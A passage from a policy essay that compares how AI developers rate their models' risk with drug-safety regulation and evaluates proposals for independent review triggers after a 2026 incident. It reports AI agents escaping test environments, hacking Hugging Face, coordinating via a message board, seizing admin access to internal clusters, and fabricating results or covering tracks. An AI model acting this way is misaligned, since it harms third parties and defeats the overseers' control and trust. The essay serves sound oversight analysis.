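| Anthropic's break-ins | Anthropic, AISI and METR | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its trust could request a nonbinding outside review |
| Vioxx | Mainly Merck | Merck, the FDA and academics | Merck and the FDA on the label, Merck on withdrawal | Merck and the US government | Merck could resist a label change |
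| Avandia | GSK, then two outside researchers | The FDA, its advisers and academics | The FDA | The US government, partly from industry fees | GSK |
| Elevidys | Sarepta, doctors and the FDA | Sarepta and the FDA | Sarepta on shipments, the FDA on the label | Sarepta and the US government, partly from industry fees | Sarepta |

In all three AI cases, the developer made the decision through people it paid. Such decisions can still be strict. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, and Merck withdrew Vioxx without an order from the FDA. But both companies had unusually clear evidence by then. A financial interest probably has more influence when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was after VIGOR and after the July intrusion, because people can defend the interpretation that suits them in good faith.

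In several cases, people who weren't paid by the decider prompted action. Nissen and Wolski did this with Avandia, and AISI's results were the main reason Anthropic raised its misalignment rating. Hugging Face found the attack on its own systems before OpenAI did. This is encouraging, but it can't be relied on. The two victims that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed nothing, and Nissen and Wolski had enough data only because of a lawsuit over another drug.

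Outsiders who depend on a company for evidence may also have to accept its limits on what they can examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only the period from July 7 to July 13, which is shorter than the period the two organizations give. By Fortune's account, the June 27 alert fell outside the requested period.

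The right to appeal in drug law mostly protects the maker. Sarepta could contest a warning it thought excessive, but a patient who thought the warning too weak had no equivalent way to contest it. An AI developer that sets its own model's tier has no reason to appeal, so only outsiders might want to. Hugging Face couldn't ask anyone to review the research model's tier, even though the model had attacked it.

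### Limits of the drug comparison

A good drug trial has a control group. Merck could compare Vioxx with a placebo, and the difference ended the argument. Nobody has a comparison run from July 2026 in which OpenAI's same agents had no message board. Researchers could try to create one, because a developer can rerun a model from the same starting point thousands of times, which no doctor can do with a patient. In this respect, the evidence about AI could be better than the evidence about drugs. But researchers would need access to the research model, which OpenAI has locked away.

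A drug also stays the same. The Vioxx that Merck withdrew in 2004 was the same chemical the FDA had approved in 1999, so every trial added to what people knew about it. AI developers replace their models every few months. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the intrusion, and two more GPT-6 models later that September. A three-year delay, the median for modern drugs in the study by Onakpoya and colleagues, would outlast several generations of models. Evidence about an old model may still apply to its successor, but someone has to judge how similar the two are, as the FDA did when a patient died after receiving a different Sarepta therapy.

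Even a single model can change in ways a pill doesn't, because its abilities depend on the tools it has, how long it may reason and how many copies work together. It may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, whereas a pill's chemistry is the same in a trial as at home.

Drug makers face a regulator that can demand records and order a new label. The AI developers in these cases mostly faced journalists, voluntary evaluators and, much later, a state attorney general. So where drug decisions turned out better, the FDA's legal powers may explain more of the difference than its scientific methods. If an AI developer adopted those methods but no regulator had similar powers over it, its decisions might improve little.

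The comparison with drug regulation is weakest for harm before release. Most of the disputes over Vioxx and Avandia came after the FDA had approved the drugs for sale, whereas the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models happened during tests. A patient's death in a clinical trial is a closer parallel, although trial participants have agreed to take part and Hugging Face had not.

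Drugs also tend to harm patients one at a time, which gave Sarepta a chance to stop infusions for the patients who seemed most at risk. The Critical tier is meant for far larger harms, which a single attack might cause. A developer can't count on seeing smaller incidents first, so a clean record is much less reassuring for a powerful model than for a drug that millions of people have taken.

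## Proposals for triggers the developer does not control

Hugging Face could not ask anyone to review the tier of the model that had attacked it. Since then, researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed ways for outsiders to force such a review, or at least safeguards while it takes place. The EU's Article 90 alerts already let independent experts prompt an investigation, but they probably don't cover a model its developer never released.

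An independent trigger needs an event that sets it off, someone to act on it, an automatic consequence and a way to end that consequence. Most of the proposals specify only some of these.

### METR's root-cause investigations

In July 2026 METR urged AI companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. In a report that May, it had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, inventing results or covering their tracks.

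An investigation would establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause, such as a training run that had rewarded similar behavior, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior
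- read complete transcripts or use the original test environments
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes.

Being able to run the model matters most for a tier decision. Investigators could give the same hacking task to one copy of a model and then to a hundred, and measure how far each attempt got. METR could not run such tests in August, because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model.

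But METR's questions are mainly about why a model misbehaved, while a capability threshold describes what it can do. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says the goal of such "model forensics" is either to exonerate the model because it made a mistake or to build a compelling case that it meant to cause harm. Investigators could clear a model of bad intent without deciding which tier it belongs in, unless their terms required them to.

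The proposal is also weak as a trigger. The company keeps the log, decides which incidents are serious and invites the investigators. Nothing happens to the model while they investigate, and METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR suggests narrower first inquiries to get the basic facts out sooner.

Any investigation depends on the records the developer has kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published by GovAI, recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and provide them to investigators on request. It also proposes what an incident report should contain. Of the academic proposals, this one is closest to drug safety monitoring, where a shared format lets analysts compare thousands of reports. As with drug reports, though, nobody could calculate an incident rate from these reports without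 knowing the total number of runs.

### An accident board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transportation accidents without waiting for an invitation from the airline or shipping company. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but other agencies write and enforce the safety rules. Its investigators therefore have no earlier approval of their own to defend, unlike the FDA staff who had approved Avandia.

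A reader who commented on METR's report wanted OpenAI to give a neutral party "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". If OpenAI did not, the reader wrote, legislators should consider requiring an investigation whenever an incident crosses a preset severity level. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that members of Congress had proposed a board for cyber and AI incidents. Senator Mark Warner had already introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which aims to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents.

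The board's investigation of a midair collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows how this can work. The NTSB says it issued urgent recommendations that March and that the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. It finished the investigation about a year after the crash. An AI board could similarly recommend restrictions on a model within weeks and take longer to explain what went wrong.

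The NTSB's simulation indicated that a warning system could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. But the board complained that the ALERT Act, a bill in Congress, did not fully implement its recommendations. In July 2026, legislators were still deadlocked over competing measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). An AI board with the same powers could say publicly that a model belonged in OpenAI's Critical tier, which OpenAI would find hard to ignore, but the board could not change the model's tier.

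Finding staff would probably be harder than finding money. The NTSB requested $145 million in its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, plus a one-time $42 million mainly for new premises, to cover accidents in every form of transportation. But many of the people who can trace the behavior of a thousand agents work for the companies they would have to investigate.

A more serious objection is that companies may report less if a report can lead to penalties. An agent that escapes inside a company's network may leave evidence only in that company's logs, whereas a plane crash is hard to hide. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch thought the public was lucky to learn of the July intrusion at all, partly because Hugging Face disclosed it first.

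One approach is to protect people who report honestly. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes a House subcommittee's proposal for a similar program covering AI in the US military, with provisions for protected disclosures.

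Such protection would help less with AI tiers. A pilot who reports a mistake usually keeps flying, but a developer that reports an incident may lose the use of its model, even if nobody fines it. Legislators would therefore also have to make the penalty for concealment worse than being moved to a higher tier. Drug law does this fairly well, because a maker that repeatedly fails to report side effects can lose approval for the drug. California's maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53 is probably much less than the cost of delaying a major model.

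### Licensed verifiers

California has passed a law on independent verifiers, but it does not require anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9 (GovBuddy, 2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry and independence standards for AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

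SB 813 creates no trigger. A developer can build and release a model without hiring a verifier, and any verifier it hires can't change the model's tier. The law may still be useful later, because a legislature that wanted to require reviews would already have a list of qualified reviewers.

Legislators changed the bill substantially before passing it. An early version would have protected developers from injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their models, according to *SB 813*, an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. This would have given developers a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive.

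Other bills would make audits compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from July, describes two of them:

| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in the July analysis | Passed by the legislature and awaiting the governor's signature | Discussion draft in the US House |
| How often | Every year | Twice a year |
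| What the auditor checks | Whether the developer complies with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework | The same kind of compliance, and whether the framework is adequate |
| Who can act on the findings | The state attorney general and emergency management agency can see the reports | A federal center can refer problems to the US attorney general |

*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an audit to include judging whether a framework is adequate, which would matter in a case like OpenAI's. An auditor who checked only compliance would have to work with undefined words such as "many" and "novel". One who also judged adequacy could tell OpenAI that the threshold was too vague to apply. But as the committee describes them, both bills mainly set a schedule for audits, so the auditor might arrive months after an incident.

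Another difficulty is who pays the verifier. SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it assesses market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but a verifier that often disappoints its clients may not get hired again. Experts' opinions on the diabetes drug Avandia tended to match their financial ties.

Anthropic proposed a partial remedy in a policy framework it published in June. The company said that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer, and that the government could fund them directly or arrange a common pool of money. This would work better if a public body also chose the evaluator for each case, so that a developer couldn't replace one whose requests it disliked. Sarepta had no such option with the FDA, even though drug makers pay the agency fees.

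Industry groups object that there aren't enough competent auditors. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. They are largely right about the present, since even METR and Redwood had to leave the review of most of the July transcripts to one of the models involved. Anthropic's answer is to fund new evaluators and consider licensing them. That seems better than waiting, because few people will train as auditors if nobody is required to hire them.

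### Government tests and shutdown orders

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced models to airplanes and argued that the government should require independent tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If a model did not meet high safety standards, he wrote, its release "should be blocked or reversed".

The same month, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tested GPT-5.3-Codex. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the center could not block a release under this plan. According to Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), the center also belongs to an agency that develops consensus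 standards and does not regulate.

Both proposals would do little about models like the one behind most of the July attack, which OpenAI never meant to release, if the tests took place only before release. To cover such models, a government institute would need the right to test models that developers use only internally.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to covering such models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to carry out these orders. The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director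 of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Roll Call describes the power as limited to certain emergencies.

The government had done something similar that June without a special law. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised the concerns. Anthropic replied that the risks were no different from those of other models on the market.

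This was an independent trigger in practice, and it worked very quickly. It also supports the objection that false alarms can stop useful work, since customers lost two models over what Anthropic called a "narrow potential jailbreak". Just Security criticized the government for acting without a formal, binding process. Without one, a company can't know what evidence will justify a shutdown or what it must show to end one. Emergency drug suspensions, which require a specific finding and an expedited hearing, are a better example to follow.

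Congress does not appear to have passed any of these federal proposals. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that 26 House members started a caucus on AI safety in November and cited the July breach as a reason. Seven were Republicans, although the White House opposes regulating AI.

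OpenAI's head of global affairs called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules and endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally backs a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. Legislators should look closely at which rules the company supports, though Brockman's backing of the group doesn't make that support insincere.

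### Committees with stopping rules

A standing committee modeled on the safety boards in drug trials could act before an incident reached anyone outside the company. It could receive a developer's monitoring alerts directly and apply a written rule, such as stopping any evaluation in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. The developer could resume the evaluation only with the committee's consent.

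Nobody seems to have published a complete plan for such a committee, but several people have proposed parts of one. Lehane wants governments to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI promised in October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026), that it would soon publish concrete proposals on the pace of development. Baird wants Congress to require "embedded independent reviewers" right away, and Linch wants outside auditors to watch all internal use of models. Linch also warned employees of AI companies that they would start to rationalize bad decisions if nobody drew clear lines in advance.

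OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is already a stopping rule. A committee would decide whether to resume, instead of the company, which has an interest in finishing its evaluation.

The rule would produce false alarms. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each case had stopped one evaluation for two days, OpenAI would have lost more than 160 days of evaluation time, spread over many projects. That loss would matter, but many of the stops could have been shorter, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after July anyway.

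The committee could also cause delay by failing to decide. OpenAI evidently worries about this, since its framework says its Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster". A deadline would help. The committee could have two days to extend a pause and give its reasons, after which the developer could appeal to a regulator.

A written rule makes it harder for anyone to explain away a clear warning, but a developer might avoid the rule by changing the definitions. If the rule applied only to agents that reached the internet "without permission", the developer could give them permission. The committee would therefore also need some discretion, so that it could stop a dangerous evaluation that the rule didn't cover. The safety board for APPROVe, a trial of Vioxx, had no stopping rule and still recommended ending the trial.

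### A presumption in favor of the higher tier

A legislature could also shift the burden of proof to the developer. After a serious incident, the law would presume that every model involved belonged in the higher tier, and the safeguards for that tier would apply immediately. The developer could end the presumption by showing an independent reviewer that the model did not meet the threshold. No company or legislator appears to have proposed this for AI tiers.

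The closest idea in drug law is the power to withdraw a drug that "is not shown to be safe". A drug usually keeps its approval until its maker has had a chance at a hearing. A presumption about an AI model would take effect before the developer had that chance, so it should be easier to reverse.

The hardest part is defining a serious incident. Lehane provides a good starting point, although he proposed it for a different purpose. He wants companies to notify affected organizations when models get around those organizations' security controls without authorization and "materially access, alter, or destroy" protected systems or confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion clearly fits. A reviewer could apply this wording without deciding whether an attack was "novel" or whether Hugging Face was "critical", and the victim would hold much of the evidence.

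This definition would also catch less capable models. Anthropic's models broke into real companies partly by guessing weak passwords, which is weak evidence that they could defeat a well-protected target. The presumption could apply only when a model had used a previously unknown flaw, but developers would then have a reason to dispute whether the flaw was already known. It may be better to accept some false alarms and settle them quickly.

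GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how a false alarm might affect a developer and its customers. Because a small share of the agents in July ran on Sol, a presumption would have put a model with many customers in the Critical tier, even if Sol could not have carried out the attack alone. OpenAI could have used its test results to rebut the presumption, and a reviewer with a 30-day deadline might have returned Sol to High by late August. In the meantime, customers could have kept using Sol if the reviewer accepted its public safeguards as adequate.

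The presumption would have been a very small burden on OpenAI in the case of the research model, because the company soon stopped using that model. If OpenAI preferred to keep it restricted, the company could have left it in the higher tier.

### The proposals on four dates in 2026

The comparison below applies these mechanisms to the July intrusion as if all of them had been in force since May 2026. It treats the Kill Switch Act's reporting duty as covering only serious emergencies and uses Lehane's definition for the presumption. The answers are estimates because the proposals leave many details open.

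| Mechanism | May 26: OpenAI staff see agents on the internet without permission | June 27: a tool flags suspicious scanning | July 16: Hugging Face discloses the attack | July 21: OpenAI discloses its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation as METR proposes | Only if OpenAI considered it serious | Only if OpenAI considered it serious | No, because nobody knew whose agents they were | Yes |
| Accident board | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, using Hugging Face's evidence | Already investigating |
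| Scheduled audit | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence |
| Government test before release | No | No | No | No |
| Homeland Security order | Probably not | Probably not | No, because there was no company to order | Yes, if the department judged it an emergency |
| Committee with a stopping rule | Yes, if staff had to report to it | Yes, if the alert went to it directly | Already triggered | Already triggered |
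| Presumption of the higher tier | No | No | No, because nobody had identified the models | Yes |

Only the committee would reliably have acted before the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. It could have stopped the agents 46 days earlier, on May 26, or 14 days earlier, on June 27. But it would have depended entirely on information from inside OpenAI. The staff who saw the agents in May do not seem to have told the people who needed to know, so a committee that waited to be told might have learned nothing.

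The committee's power to refuse a restart could have mattered even more than its power to stop the evaluation. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7, and the agents soon found another way out. If OpenAI had needed an outsider's consent to resume, that person might have asked beforehand whether this could happen.

An auditor would have needed good timing to find the problem. An annual visit on a random day had about a 13% chance of falling in the 46 days before the attack, and two visits a year, six months apart, would have raised that to about 25%. The auditor would also have had to notice the message board, which OpenAI's leaders did not know about.

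A different advantage of the accident board is that it could start its investigation with the victim. On July 16, nobody outside OpenAI knew which company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A board could have ordered every large developer to search its records for traffic to Hugging Face's servers. The attack was over by then, but a quick answer might have prevented OpenAI's agents from taking over one of the company's own research clusters on July 19.

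By July 21, it was too late for the presumption or a shutdown order to prevent either event, but both would still have affected what OpenAI could do next. Homeland Security could have kept the research model shut down until it was satisfied with the safeguards. The presumption would have given the model a Critical rating on the day OpenAI disclosed its involvement. To remove that rating, OpenAI would have had to explain why the model did not meet the threshold, and it still has not done so.

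Even then, Lehane's definition would have missed the internal model from Astra's family, one of the models OpenAI had most reason to examine, because the administrator access it regained on July 19 was to OpenAI's own systems. A definition that covers only attacks on other organizations leaves the developer to judge every escape that stays inside its network, including those in May and June that came before the attack on Hugging Face.
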